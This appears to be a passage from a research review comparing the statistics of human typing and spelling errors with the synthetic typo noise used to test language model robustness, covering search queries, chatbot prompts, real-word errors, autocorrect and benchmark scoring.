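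Keyboard-aware noise overstates the share of substitutions that hit a neighbouring key. Belinkov and Bisk's program always substitutes a neighbour, so its share is 100 percent, compared with 58 percent for human typists and 16 percent for random replacement of d. An equal mix of neighbour and random substitutions would match the human share, but not the other patterns in human errors. After neighbours, Lessenberry's typists most often struck the mirror-image letter, which is typed by the same finger of the other hand, such as k for d. Grudin also found that typists were more likely to replace a rare letter with a common neighbour than the reverse, even after adjusting for letter frequency.

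Applying these percentages to phones would be risky, because most of Palin and colleagues' volunteers typed with two thumbs, and a thumb that covers half the keyboard has no obvious mirror-image key. Even for typewriters, Grudin warns that a count of intended and struck letters loses the context that usually identifies the cause of an error. Baba and Suzuki give the example "puclic" for "public", where the typist plainly typed the coming c too early. A table of letters would show only that c replaced b. They found that such look-ahead errors were common.

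Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes many swaps to poor timing between the hands, and their program swaps two letters only if different hands type them. The rule allows "teh" for "the", as well as "it" for "ti", a swap that Kernighan and colleagues (1990) found 48 times in 44 million words of news agency text. But Belinkov and Bisk list four swaps from their German data, and two of them, "Eltren" for "Eltern" and "nichst" for "nichts", exchange letters that the left hand types. Four examples can't show how common such swaps are, but they do show that the rule excludes some errors people make.

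### Position in the word and length of the word

In finished text, people seldom get the first letter of a word wrong. First-letter errors made up 3.3 percent of the misspellings in Pollock and Zamora's scientific text, 7 percent of those in Mitton's essays, and 1.4 percent of the 568 typing errors in Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop (1983). Uniform random noise affects the first letter of a five-letter word about 20 percent of the time, and that of a ten-letter word about 10 percent. In the scientific text, 23 percent of all errors were in the third letter.

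People type the start of a word no more accurately than the rest. Among the errors that Baba and Suzuki's participants corrected, missing letters were most common at the very beginning of words, and extra and replaced letters were common at both ends. In lists of common misspellings, by contrast, errors of every type cluster in the middle. Baba and Suzuki attribute this difference to the "bathtub effect": people remember the beginnings and ends of words best, so they notice and fix errors there. In a 40,000-word collection of conversations that deaf people typed over text telephones, 15 percent of the errors were in the first letter. This fits the explanation, since people in a live conversation probably go back to correct errors less often.

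Zhao and colleagues' program places errors more often in the middle and at the end of words, following a 2013 book on name matching. Baba and Suzuki's data support placing more errors in the middle but not at the end, at least for text that the writer has had a chance to correct.

The figures on word length disagree even more:

- Misspellings of three or four letters were 9.2 percent of the total in Pollock and Zamora's scientific text.
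- Short words accounted for about 1.5 percent of 1,377 errors that Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop gathered from several sources, including text by three adults who considered themselves very bad spellers.
- Words of two to four letters accounted for over 63 percent of more than 2,000 different errors in the text-telephone conversations.

We can learn little from these shares about how error-prone short words are, because the shares also depend on how many short words the text contains. Short words are much more common in conversation than in chemistry abstracts, for example. A useful measure would be the number of errors in words of each length divided by the number of words of that length. Without that measure, Zhao and colleagues' square-root weighting is a reasonable guess.

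### Doubled letters, vowels and repeated misspellings

When people don't know how a word is spelled, their errors concentrate where English spelling is hard to predict from the sound, such as at doubled letters. In the lists of common misspellings, Baba and Suzuki found that people dropped one of two identical letters, as in "tomorow", significantly more often than other letters, relative to the number of opportunities. They found no such difference among the errors that their participants corrected while typing.

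Vowels show the same contrast. In the lists, vowel substitutions ("visable") were far more common than consonant substitutions ("eazy"), while the corrected errors showed no notable difference. Baba and Suzuki conclude that wrong consonants and other conspicuous errors are easier to notice. A simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast is that a writer who believes "visable" is correct has no reason to press backspace, even after rereading it carefully.

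Keyboard-aware noise cannot produce many of these errors. Kernighan and colleagues found 238 cases of "a" typed for "e" among some 25,000 misspellings in the news agency text, and the two letters are not neighbours on the keyboard. Uniform random noise can produce such errors, but when it replaces a vowel, it picks another of the five vowels only 4 times in 25.

Pollock and Zamora found that most misspellings rarely recurred, apart from a few common ones such as "teh". This limits hybrid noise, because a list of familiar misspellings leaves out most of the rare ones. Specific letter errors recur far more often than whole misspellings do. Kernighan and colleagues counted 436 cases of an extra s after e and 231 of a missing t after i, in many different words. A learned noise model can use such counts to produce plausible errors that are not on any list.

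### The hand count of German errors

Belinkov and Bisk sorted by hand about 40 of the German errors they had used as natural noise. They attributed 34 percent to the sounds of the language and 32 percent to missing letters. The rest included wrong verb forms, swaps, extra letters and spelling variants. They concluded that their synthetic noise does not directly capture the most common human errors, and that generating good synthetic errors will probably require knowledge of sounds and grammar.

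The percentages are rough. In a sample of 40 errors, the two largest groups have about 14 and 13 members, so they differ by a single error. Even if the sample was random, each share has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The categories also overlap. Belinkov and Bisk class "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" as an error of sound, although it lacks a letter, and "erfaren" for "erfahren" as a missing letter, although the h is silent. Reclassifying a few such cases would change the order of the groups.

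The source of the errors is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Some came from people learning German, who probably make many errors because they don't know the correct form. The rest came from Zesch's Wikipedia collection, which contains only real-word errors. The sample therefore largely lacks everyday slips by native speakers that produce non-words, which may well be the most common errors in typed German. The count is good evidence that phonetic errors exist and are not rare among learners, but not that they make up a third of German errors.

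The part of the conclusion about missing letters depends on the programs Belinkov and Bisk used. Their four kinds of synthetic noise swap letters, scramble them in two ways, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. None of them deletes letters. Deletions are easy to add, and many later programs include them. Misspellings based on sound are harder to imitate because a program needs information about which spellings sound alike.

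### Why the estimates disagree

Correction changes the profile of typing errors more than anything else does. The desktop typists whose errors Dhakal and colleagues analysed in detail made about 3.1 errors per hundred characters, while the full group left about 1.2 per hundred in the text. So people fixed roughly three in five, but they fixed some kinds more often than others. Accurate counts of errors made and errors left can therefore differ in where the errors fall and how often they involve doubled letters or vowels.

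People typing on phones left twice as many errors in their text as people using physical keyboards (2.34 versus 1.17 percent) and pressed backspace less often (1.89 versus 2.29 times per sentence). Palin and colleagues suggest that correcting an error takes more effort on a phone. If so, finished phone text should contain more of the errors that desktop users would erase, except those that autocorrect removes.

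Copying also differs from composing, because people who compose must spell from memory and think about what to write as they type. Most of the figures on neighbouring keys and operations come from copying, while those on doubled letters and vowels come from lists of misspellings. No study has measured all of these features in the same writers.

Some differences come from what the researchers counted. Pollock and Zamora's 94 percent covers only non-word errors, while Mitton's 69 percent also includes errors that produce another dictionary word. The age of the text also matters. Spelling checkers were much less common when these two studies appeared, and they now underline many of the errors that the older counts include.

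### Human errors beside uniform random noise

The human column below combines several groups of writers, from typists of the 1920s to phone users of 2018 and 2019, so it does not describe any one of them. The random column assumes that all letters and positions are equally likely. Where the result depends on how the program chooses among the four operations, the table gives both versions.

| Feature | Human errors | Uniform random noise |
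|---|---|---|
| One edit from the intended word | 69% in handwritten essays, 94% in scientific text | 100% with one edit per chosen word; 90% of altered five-letter words if 5% of characters change |
| Missing letters | 26% of errors made on desktop keyboards, 34% of errors in scientific text | 2% if all strings are equally likely (five-letter words), 25% if all operations are |
| Replacement by a neighbour in the same row | 43% on typewriters | At most 8% |
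| Replacement by any neighbour in the row or column | 58% on typewriters | 16% for a letter such as d |
| Swaps | Often between letters typed by different hands | Any two adjacent letters |
| Error in the first letter | 1.4% to 7% in most counts, 15% in live typed conversation | About 20% in five-letter words, 10% in ten-letter words |
| Errors in short words | 9% in scientific text, over 63% in conversation (slightly different definitions of "short") | Depends only on how many short words the text has and how the program picks words |
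| One of two identical letters missing | More common than other missing letters in lists of misspellings | No more common than other missing letters |
| Wrong vowel for a vowel | Far more common than a wrong consonant for a consonant in lists of misspellings | 16% of replaced vowels become another vowel |
| The same misspelling again | A few, such as "teh", recur often and most do not | "teh" is about one in 180 typos of "the" if all strings are equally likely |

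## How often search queries and chatbot prompts contain errors

In most counts, 10 to 17 percent of web searches contain a spelling error. There is no comparable figure for chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a hand-checked count of typos in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat, three large public collections of chatbot conversations. The nearest substitutes are counts of errors in developer-written prompts and automatic scores of chat messages.

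### Misspelled search queries

Two Microsoft researchers, Cucerzan and Brill, wrote in *Spelling correction as an iterative process* (2004) that roughly 10 to 15 percent of search queries contain errors, but they gave no source. Later papers still cite this figure. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) repeats the range, citing their paper and one from 2002. It also cites older figures of up to 20 percent for rare queries and 26 percent for academic search engines.

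Cucerzan and Brill's sample is better evidence than their estimate. Two annotators checked 1,044 different queries from one day's log and corrected 180 of them, or 17 percent. The paper defines errors broadly, including valid words that make little sense as a search ("golf war" for "gulf war") and misplaced spaces ("chat inspanich"). The annotators also had to guess what people wanted. They corrected "gogle" to "goggle", although the person may well have been looking for Google.

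The 17 percent is a share of different queries, not of searches. In one log, 4,834 searches spelled "albert einstein" correctly, and 793 used one of 17 other spellings that Cucerzan and Brill list. Those 17 made up 14 percent of these searches but 94 percent of the different spellings. A sample that includes each query only once therefore gives rare misspellings too much weight.

The largest hand-checked collection is the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* (Hagen, Potthast and colleagues, 2017). It has 54,772 web queries, with alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 16.7 percent.

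Search companies report similar figures. Google said in October 2020 that one query in ten is misspelled, and repeated the figure in 2021 without explaining how it counted. Microsoft's *Speller100*, a 2021 post about the Bing search engine, puts the share at about 15 percent. The gap could come from different definitions or language mixes as easily as from different users. For product searches, *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) gives roughly 13 percent.

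The newest large log comes from Sri Lanka's national medicines register. Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle (2026), in *Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance*, compared 1,497,304 searches with the names of registered medicines. About 85 percent matched a name exactly, apart from differences in capitals and punctuation. About 10 percent were one Levenshtein edit away, 3 percent were two edits away and 2 percent were further away. But the 15 percent without an exact match includes partial names as well as misspellings, so an unfinished search for "paracetamo" would count the same as a spelling mistake.

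All these figures are per query, and Cucerzan and Brill report that the average query has fewer than three words. If every query had three words and errors occurred independently in each word, an error in 10 to 15 percent of queries would mean an error in about 3.5 to 5.3 percent of words.

### Why spelling checkers miscount

Checking by hand is slow, so many researchers count errors with a spelling checker, which flags any word that its dictionary lacks. Many of those words are correct, such as names, brands, abbreviations, slang, pieces of code or words from another language. In 2004, Cucerzan and Brill gave "blog" and "shrek" as examples of new words that a fixed dictionary would lack. A larger dictionary would flag fewer correct words but miss more errors that happen to spell another word. Checkers already miss errors like "average home coast" for "average home cost", an example from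 Google.

Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen (2024), in *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction*, compared two common spelling checkers with a hand count of errors in 200 queries from ANTIQUE, a question-answering test set. By hand, they found 63 errors in 53 of the queries. The most common error was a missing apostrophe, as in "don t", which they think a program probably removed before the queries were logged. A hand count can therefore include errors that users did not make.

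Hunspell, the checker in OpenOffice and Mozilla software, fixed 14 of the 63 errors and made wrong changes to 52 queries. Another checker, pyspellchecker, fixed 17 errors and made wrong changes to 75 queries, such as turning "wifi" into "wife". Some of the wrong changes were bad corrections of real errors, such as changing "rabit" to "habit".

False alarms are easier to isolate in a cleaner set of 54 queries from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. Zelch and colleagues found only four errors in the set, yet pyspellchecker made wrong changes to 23 queries, at least 19 of which contained no errors. Lahmann (2024) tested the same two checkers on queries from Hagen and colleagues' corpus and found both unsuitable because they wrongly change abbreviations and names.

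Language models also make mistakes when correcting queries. GPT-3.5 fixed 48 of the 63 errors in ANTIQUE but made wrong changes to 42 queries.

A hand-checked sample can correct a checker's count. If the checker raises F flags, a share p of them are real errors, and it flags a share r of all the real errors in the text, then

number of real errors = F × p / r.

Researchers can estimate p by checking a sample of the flags by hand. Estimating r takes more work because someone also has to read text that the checker did not flag. If researchers estimate only p, their corrected count still omits the errors the checker missed.

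### Prompts that developers wrote

Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *PromptSet*, collected more than 61,000 different prompts from Python programs on GitHub. They ran the spell checker cspell on the English prompts, and it raised nearly 28,000 flags. Many were for names and programming terms, so the researchers excluded capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989 flags. Two of the researchers independently checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33 to 40 percent to be real errors. From this they estimate that about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

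Taking 33 to 40 percent of 16,989 gives about 5,600 to 6,800 errors in roughly 49,000 English prompts, or one error for every seven to nine prompts. The share of prompts with an error is smaller if some prompts contain several, but the count leaves out real-word errors and misspelled words with a capital letter. Without the filter and the hand check, the same data would have given more than one error for every two prompts.

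These prompts are also very different from chat messages. Developers write them as part of a program, can revise them, and may send the same text to a model thousands of times. Someone chatting usually types a message once and may not reread it.

Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, reported a far higher figure for another set of GitHub prompts. They ran pyspellchecker on 24,800 prompts from 92 repositories (project folders), and it flagged spelling errors in 55.2 percent of the prompts. They do not report checking the results by hand. Much of the 55.2 percent is probably false alarms, since pyspellchecker changed so many correct search queries.

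Li and colleagues found the highest share, 96.7 percent, in repositories that hold prompts for a single application, and suggest that long prompts are hard to maintain and get little quality control. But a long prompt is more likely to contain a flagged word even if its author is just as careful. If flags are independent, as in the conversion from character rates to word rates, the median lengths imply these rough rates per word:

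| Type of repository | Median length in words | Prompts with a flag | Implied flags per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching material | 13 | 20.5% | 1.7 |
| Prompt collections | 46 | 56.0% | 1.8 |
| Single applications | 475 | 96.7% | 0.7 |

The application prompts have the fewest flags per word, so the figures give no reason to think that their authors were careless.

### Messages to chatbots

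Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to an error count for chatbot logs in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four messages on one task. They had language models play the user in the same tasks, and ran LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, on both sets of user messages. The real users had an error rate of 9.17, and the seven kinds of simulated user had rates from 1.98 to 10.77. Five of the seven had lower rates than the real users, which is partly why Liu and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users may make a chatbot look better than it is.

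The real users' figure of 9.17 cannot be used as a typo rate, because its unit is unclear and a grammar checker also flags problems other than misspellings, such as missing capitals and punctuation. If the figure means errors per conversation, it equals about six per 100 words, since the real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. One of the simulated users, GPT-5.2 with the instruction to act as "a human user", had a rate of 9.91. It may have imitated careless typing, or its messages may have broken rules unrelated to spelling.

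People may also write less carefully to a chatbot than to a person. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to language model chatbots. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each message's grammar fluency from 1 to 5, and the average score was 5.3 percent higher for messages to human agents.

The 5.3 percent difference is in a score for grammar and sentence structure, and a message can score badly without any misspellings. Zhang and Yu give "paris next month. flights hotels?" as an example of a message with the lowest score. Their result is good evidence that people write more tersely to chatbots, but it doesn't show whether they also make more typing errors.

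*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports an experiment with live chats between people and AI agents. An automatic check found about twice as many spelling errors in the people's messages as in the agents'. If the agents spelled nearly everything correctly, most of the errors found in their messages were false alarms, and up to half of those found in the people's messages could be too. But agents in a Turing test may misspell words on purpose, so the errors found in their messages may be real.

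### Real error rates beside benchmark noise rates

The best available figure for spelling mistakes per word in ordinary typed prose comes from Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. They paid people to write relationship advice to a friend in at least 500 characters, and used Hunspell to count the spelling mistakes in 1,085 of the texts. The average was 0.77 mistakes per 100 words. They checked each text against both British and American spelling and kept the larger count, so a British writer's "colour" would count as a mistake. The count excludes errors that produce another real word.

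Suppose someone types a 30-word prompt at that rate, and each word has the same independent chance of containing an error. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0077)^30 ≈ 0.21,

or about 21 percent. The expected number of errors is 0.23. A benchmark that alters 10 percent of words puts three errors into every such prompt, 13 times as many. Under the same assumptions, only about one real prompt in 600 would have three or more.

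The assumptions matter a good deal because people's error rates differ widely. The standard deviation across the advice texts was 1.25 mistakes per 100 words. If everyone had the same error rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.9 in texts of the minimum length, and less in longer ones. If a quarter of users made all the errors, at 3.08 per 100 words, the average would still be 0.77, but the share of 30-word prompts with any error would fall to 15 percent. The share with three or more would rise to about one in 60, ten times the share in the first calculation.

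The next table compares human error rates with the noise rates used in several tests of language models and translation systems. The figures for the typing tests are the share of five-letter words with errors, calculated from the share of wrong characters. These are upper estimates because typing errors cluster.

| Text | Words with an error | Expected errors in 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice, Kleinberg and colleagues | 0.77% | 0.2 |
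| Web queries of three words, if 10 to 15% contain an error | 3.5% to 5.3% | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Typing test on desktop keyboards, Dhakal and colleagues | Up to 6% | 1.7 |
| Questions retyped without seeing the typing, Ravichander and colleagues | 7.4% | 2.2 |
| Typing test on phones, Palin and colleagues | Up to 11% | 3.4 |
| Benchmark in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* | 5% to 30% | 1.5 to 9 |
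| Benchmark of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues | 9% to 15% | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| Benchmark of Zhao and colleagues | About 10%, up to 70% | 3 to 21 |
| Lookup noise of Belinkov and Bisk | 40% to 51% | 12 to 15 |

Whether errors in 10 percent of words are realistic therefore depends on which users the benchmark is meant to represent. That rate is far too high for people who write a few careful paragraphs in a browser, and two to three times too high for web searches. It may be about right for people typing quickly on a phone, although the phone error rate comes from a copying test. Rates of 30 percent and above are well beyond every human average in the table. They are useful for finding the point at which a model breaks down, but not for estimating how much errors reduce its performance for ordinary users.

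Clean benchmarks contain too few errors to represent real web queries. Roughly one web query in seven contains an error, but Zelch and colleagues found only seven errors in 97 queries from two years of TREC, and four of those were missing special characters.

The estimated harm depends heavily on which error rate is used. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen models lost about five points when one word in ten had a typo. If we assume that the loss is proportional to the number of typos, it would be about 0.4 points at the error rate of the written advice and about two points at the error rate of web queries. If a quarter of the advice writers made all the errors, the models would lose about 1.5 points on that quarter's writing and none on the rest.

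## Errors that produce another real word, including autocorrect errors

Kleinberg and colleagues' count of 0.77 spelling mistakes per 100 words leaves out errors that spell another word, such as "form" for "from". Many of these errors are typing slips. Sometimes the typist substitutes a letter from a nearby word. Kukich (1992), in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, gives the example "they would bust bill us", where the b of "bill" has replaced the j of "just". A stray space can also produce real words, as when "forgot" becomes "for got".

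People also confuse words that sound or look alike, such as "there" and "their" or "ingenious" and "ingenuous". The remaining source is autocorrect, which replaces a string missing from its dictionary with a similar word that is in it, sometimes the wrong one. In one typing study, a participant who meant "should" typed "sholid", and autocorrect changed it to "solid".

### Measured shares

Kukich brings together several hand counts, including Mitton's count of errors in school essays, a list of handwriting errors by Wing and Baddeley (1980), and a study by Atwell and Elliott (1987) that classified 50 errors from each of three kinds of text.

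| Text | Errors | Share that are real words |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten school essays, Mitton | 4,128 | 40% |
| Handwriting, Wing and Baddeley | 1,185 | About 30% |
| Published and proofread text, Atwell and Elliott | 50 | 48% |
| Essays by 11- and 12-year-olds, Atwell and Elliott | 50 | 64% |
| English by non-native writers, Atwell and Elliott | 50 | 96% |

Atwell and Elliott's shares are probably higher because they include grammatical errors, which nearly always consist of real words. Grammatical and spelling errors can be hard to tell apart. Hagiwara and Mita count "want" for "what" as a spelling error, even though it makes the sentence ungrammatical, because they classify errors by how they arose.

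Both large counts come from handwriting, which has no typing slips, so the share of errors that produce real words could be quite different in typed text. If Mitton's 40 percent applied to the advice texts that Kleinberg and colleagues checked, those texts would contain about 0.5 real-word errors per 100 words, in addition to the 0.77 mistakes per 100 words that the checker found.

The share of real-word errors has probably risen since these counts, as Kukich points out, because spelling checkers remove non-word errors and leave real-word ones. Proofreading has a similar effect. In experiments that Cohen reviewed in 1980, people noticed non-words more easily than wrong words. Surprisingly, they noticed a wrong word more easily if it sounded like the right one.

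### Dictionary size and the chance of hitting a word

In *A note on undetected typing errors* (1986), Peterson calculated how often a single typing error would turn one word into another. With a list of 350,000 words, about half a percent of all possible single errors did so. But that figure counts rare long words and common short ones equally, and short words have more words one error away from them. When Peterson weighted words by how often people use them, the share rose to almost 16 percent. The weighted share was 10 percent with a list of 50,000 words and 2 percent with a small list.

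Damerau and Mays (1989) found that extending a spelling checker's word list from 50,000 to 60,000 words prevented 1,348 false alarms in 22 million words of text and let only 23 more errors through. People use uncommon words on purpose far more often than they type one by mistake. Damerau and Mays therefore disagreed with Peterson, who had concluded that spelling checkers should use small word lists suited to the topic. In robustness tests, a reported share of real-word errors means little unless the researchers also name the dictionary they used.

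The effect of word length is easy to see in an example. Fifteen words are one edit from "form", counting a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit:

- **Deletion:** for
- **Swap:** from
- **Replacement:** corm, dorm, farm, firm, foam, ford, fore, fork, fort, norm, worm
- **Insertion:** forms, forum

A large dictionary would add rare words such as "forb" and "forme". The nine-letter word "president" has only two such neighbours, "resident" and "presidents", and "something" has none in the dictionary of Norvig's program.

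If duplicate insertions are counted once, a word of n letters has up to 52n + 25 strings one edit away. The chance that a random edit produces a real word depends on how the program chooses the edit.

| | "form" | "president" |
|---|---|---|
| Different strings one edit away | 233 | 493 |
| Real words among them | 15 | 2 |
| Chance of a real word if all strings are equally likely | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance if the program first picks one of the four operations | 18% | 3% |

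The last row is higher because deletions and swaps produce few strings, so each real word among them makes up a large share. For "form", one of four deletions, one of three swaps, 11 of 100 replacements and 2 of 130 insertions produce another word, and those four rates average 18 percent. Keyboard-aware noise that replaces a random letter with the one immediately to its left or right would produce a word even more often, turning "form" into "dorm" or "firm" one time in four.

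If a program picks words evenly from ordinary text and makes one random edit in each, Peterson's 10 percent is a reasonable guess for the share of errors that produce another real word. That is well below the 30 to 40 percent in handwriting. Programs that favour long words, like that of Zhao and colleagues, should produce even fewer. A single edit also cannot turn "there" into "their" or "piece" into "peace", because both pairs are two edits apart.

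Real-word errors are therefore uncommon among synthetic typos, but a prompt with several typos can easily contain one. If each typo has a 10 percent chance of producing a word, a prompt with three typos has a 27 percent chance of containing at least one real-word error. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* defines its noise as changes that preserve the intended meaning, yet a program that swaps neighbouring letters can turn "from" into "form". The benchmark score then averages over real-word errors and typos that don't form words.

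### What autocorrect removes and what it adds

Shah and de Melo say that autocorrect now causes many real-word errors, but they give no count. To imitate these errors, they ran their corrupted text through a spelling corrector and used its highest-ranked wrong suggestion, unless it offered only one. This method is useful for producing difficult errors, but it simulates an autocorrect that nearly always fails.

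*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) reports that actual autocorrect usually succeeds. The researchers analysed data from 150 people who each copied 30 short phrases on their own Android phones. Participants turned off their usual autocorrect and used the researchers' program instead. If a word was missing from a list of 40,000, the program replaced it with a similar listed word fewer than three Levenshtein edits away.

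The program made 1,238 replacements, and 93 percent were right. Participants left 36 percent of the wrong ones in the text, or about 31 words. These failed autocorrections made up only about 2 percent of the roughly 1,350 wrong words in the finished phrases. The 1,150 or so correct replacements fixed almost as many errors as remained.

Most of the wrong replacements involved names, such as Dowd, Lara and Omaha. Palin and colleagues note that modern keyboards adapt to their users' vocabularies, so real phones may handle names better. But everyday messages probably contain more names and slang than the test phrases, which came from work emails.

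A wrong autocorrection can be further from the intended word than the original typo was. The distance has an upper limit:

d(intended, inserted) ≤ d(intended, typed) + d(typed, inserted).

"Sholid" is two edits from "should", and changing it to "solid" increases the distance to three. This distance is unusually large. On average, the wrong words were 1.85 edits from the intended word, compared with 1.54 for what the participants had typed. Keyboards that take the rest of the sentence into account might make larger changes, but we can't tell from this study because its program never changed a word by more than two edits.

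Even a fairly accurate autocorrect can greatly change the mix of errors. Suppose a text has 100 errors in the proportions found in Mitton's essays, 60 non-words and 40 real words. Autocorrect changes 50 of the non-words, gets 93 percent of them right, and turns the rest into the wrong real words. That leaves 10 non-words and about 44 real-word errors. The total falls by nearly half, but the share of real-word errors rises from 40 to 81 percent. A benchmark made up of non-word typos would represent less than a fifth of the remaining errors.

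It is less clear whether autocorrect reduces the total number of errors in practice. In Palin and colleagues' phone study, people who used autocorrect and no other typing aid left 2.4 percent of characters wrong, compared with 2.3 percent for people who used no aid. The autocorrect users typed about 43 words per minute and the others about 35, so perhaps they typed less carefully and relied on the software to fix mistakes. The two groups may also have been different kinds of typist. The team sorted the leftover errors into extra, missing and replaced letters, but did not count how many spelled another word. That number would be the most useful one for testing chatbots on phone text, and nobody appears to have published it.

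### Noticing an error and recovering the meaning

When "from" is mistyped as "frmo", readers can easily spot the error, and a language model can often detect it too because non-words tend to break into unusual tokens. When "from" is mistyped as "form", the result is a common word with its usual token or tokens, so the model can detect the error only from the surrounding text.

The surrounding text is often enough to detect an error that produces another real word. Shah and de Melo trained a small neural network to find the wrong words that their program had inserted. At the lowest noise rate, it found 89 percent of them in food reviews and 82 percent in film reviews. Of the words it flagged, 93 percent in food reviews and 86 percent in film reviews were errors. The network would probably do worse on human errors, since the same program generated its training and test data.

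Many slips that produce a real word can be detected because they make the sentence ungrammatical. When people say a wrong word, it is usually the same part of speech as the intended one, such as a noun in place of another noun. Language Log's *Slips of the finger vs. slips of the tongue* points out that typing errors differ in this respect. A typist can easily write "be" for "by", as in Kukich's example "The study was conducted mainly be John Black", but a speaker is unlikely to make that error.

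A reader may notice an error and still be unable to recover the intended word. The first three sentences in the table come from Kukich, and the last is invented.

| Sentence | Intended | Can a reader notice the error? | Can a reader recover the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are leaving in about fifteen minuets | minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there room in CIM 360? | CIS or COM | Yes, with a list of course codes | Only by knowing which courses the student needs |
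| Has Mary registered for Intro to Communication Science yet? | Computer | Only by knowing Mary's plans | Only by knowing Mary's plans |
| What is the population of Iraq? | Iran | No | No |

"CIM" is a non-word, so non-word errors can be unrecoverable too. Kukich reports a test in which seven people saw misspellings without any context and guessed the intended words correctly 74 percent of the time on average. For example, "ater" might be "after", "later", "ate" or "alter", but a reader can at least tell that it is an error.

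### How language models respond

When a typo produces another real word, a model can correct it silently, ask about it, or answer the question as written. No published experiment seems to measure these three responses in English. Sperduti and Moreo found that research on misspellings declined as large language models arrived, which may be part of the reason. The available evidence comes from related problems.

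The closest test is in Japanese, where choosing the wrong conversion of a typed sound produces a different real word. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), such substitutions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, probably because the rest of the question contained enough information. The small loss is reassuring, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model worked out the intended word or didn't need it.

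Replacing whole words does much more harm. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested five models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on science, commonsense and reading questions. Replacing words with function words, such as "the" or "of", hurt accuracy more than shuffling the letters inside words. This doesn't show that real-word errors are worse than non-word errors, because the inserted words did not resemble the originals. Someone who reads "form" can guess from its letters that "from" was meant, but "the" gives no such clue. Garg and Beck also replaced up to 100 percent of the words in the altered part of the prompt, at which point a person could not have understood many of the questions either.

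A model that silently repairs errors may also "repair" something the user meant. *The mother gave the candle the daughter* literally means that the candle received the daughter. According to *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), the ChatGPT of December 2022 gave sentences like this a non-literal reading 92 percent of the time. People also tend to read them that way. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), the newer models GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more often read implausible sentences as plausible ones when they had to do a second task at the same time.

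Models can also miss a changed word because the sentence looks familiar. *Pun Unintended* (2025) replaced the key word in puns with a word that sounds the same, which removed the pun. GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33 percent of these sentences. It may have recognised the pattern of a pun without taking enough account of the changed word. This tendency to answer the familiar question would often help a user who made a typo, but it would hurt one who meant to ask something unusual.

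Models can notice a wrong word and still fail to find the right one. On the Chinese puns in *Phun-Bench* (2026), every model identified the punning word more than 90 percent of the time but recovered the word it played on much less often. People recovered nearly all of these words.

Speech recognition, like autocorrect, can replace what the user meant with a wrong but valid word, and a model may then follow the altered text. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a case in which the software transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down". A small Qwen model that received the transcript then predicted the wrong object and the wrong action. This is only one case, and a short command gives a model little context. But people type short commands too, and a larger model might also struggle with two words.

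The best response to many of these errors would be to ask the user what they meant. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that models sometimes ask what a user means by a phrase such as "the previous one", though the people in the study rarely asked. Whether models would also ask about a valid word that seems out of place is an open question. Multiple-choice benchmarks discourage asking, because a model that asks instead of choosing an option gets no points. In one example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a multiple-choice question is faulty, and the model picks the nearest option instead of pointing out the fault.

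### Scoring questions that have changed their meaning

If a typo turns "Iran" into "Iraq", a model that gives the population of Iraq has correctly answered the question as written. The benchmark marks it wrong because the answer key is still for the original question. This should not count as a lack of robustness, since a careful person would have given the same answer.

A few such questions can account for much of a robustness gap. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on clean text and 76 percent on noisy text, and the typos have turned 3 percent of the questions into different ones. The model also scored 80 percent on the clean versions of those questions. If it answers the altered questions and every answer is marked wrong, its overall score falls by 0.03 × 80 = 2.4 percentage points. More than half of the four-point gap then comes from questions that nobody could have answered as intended.

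Zhao and colleagues avoid some of these cases by leaving numbers alone. Names need similar care, especially because autocorrect often gets them wrong. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) uses simple rules to sort speech-recognition errors in questions by whether they affect a name, a number, a function word or some other word. Researchers could sort typos the same way, then show the risky questions to people who have not seen the originals. If those people can't tell what the writer meant, the question should be scored separately, with a request for clarification counted as a good answer.

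## Programs that imitate human errors, and how people judge the results

Programs that generate typing errors range from lists of misspellings to simulations of a typist's eyes and fingers. The more elaborate ones copy more features of human errors, but researchers have rarely checked how realistic the results are.

### Lookup lists and keyboard augmenters

The simplest tools need only a list of misspellings or a map of the keyboard. NLPAug, a Python library for altering text, includes a tool of each kind. *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (Martynov, Baushenko and colleagues, 2023) classes NLPAug as a heuristic tool and contrasts it with programs that copy the error statistics of a particular text. The two groups overlap, since Augmentex, a Russian tool in the heuristic group, also replaces letters according to how often people confuse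 them.

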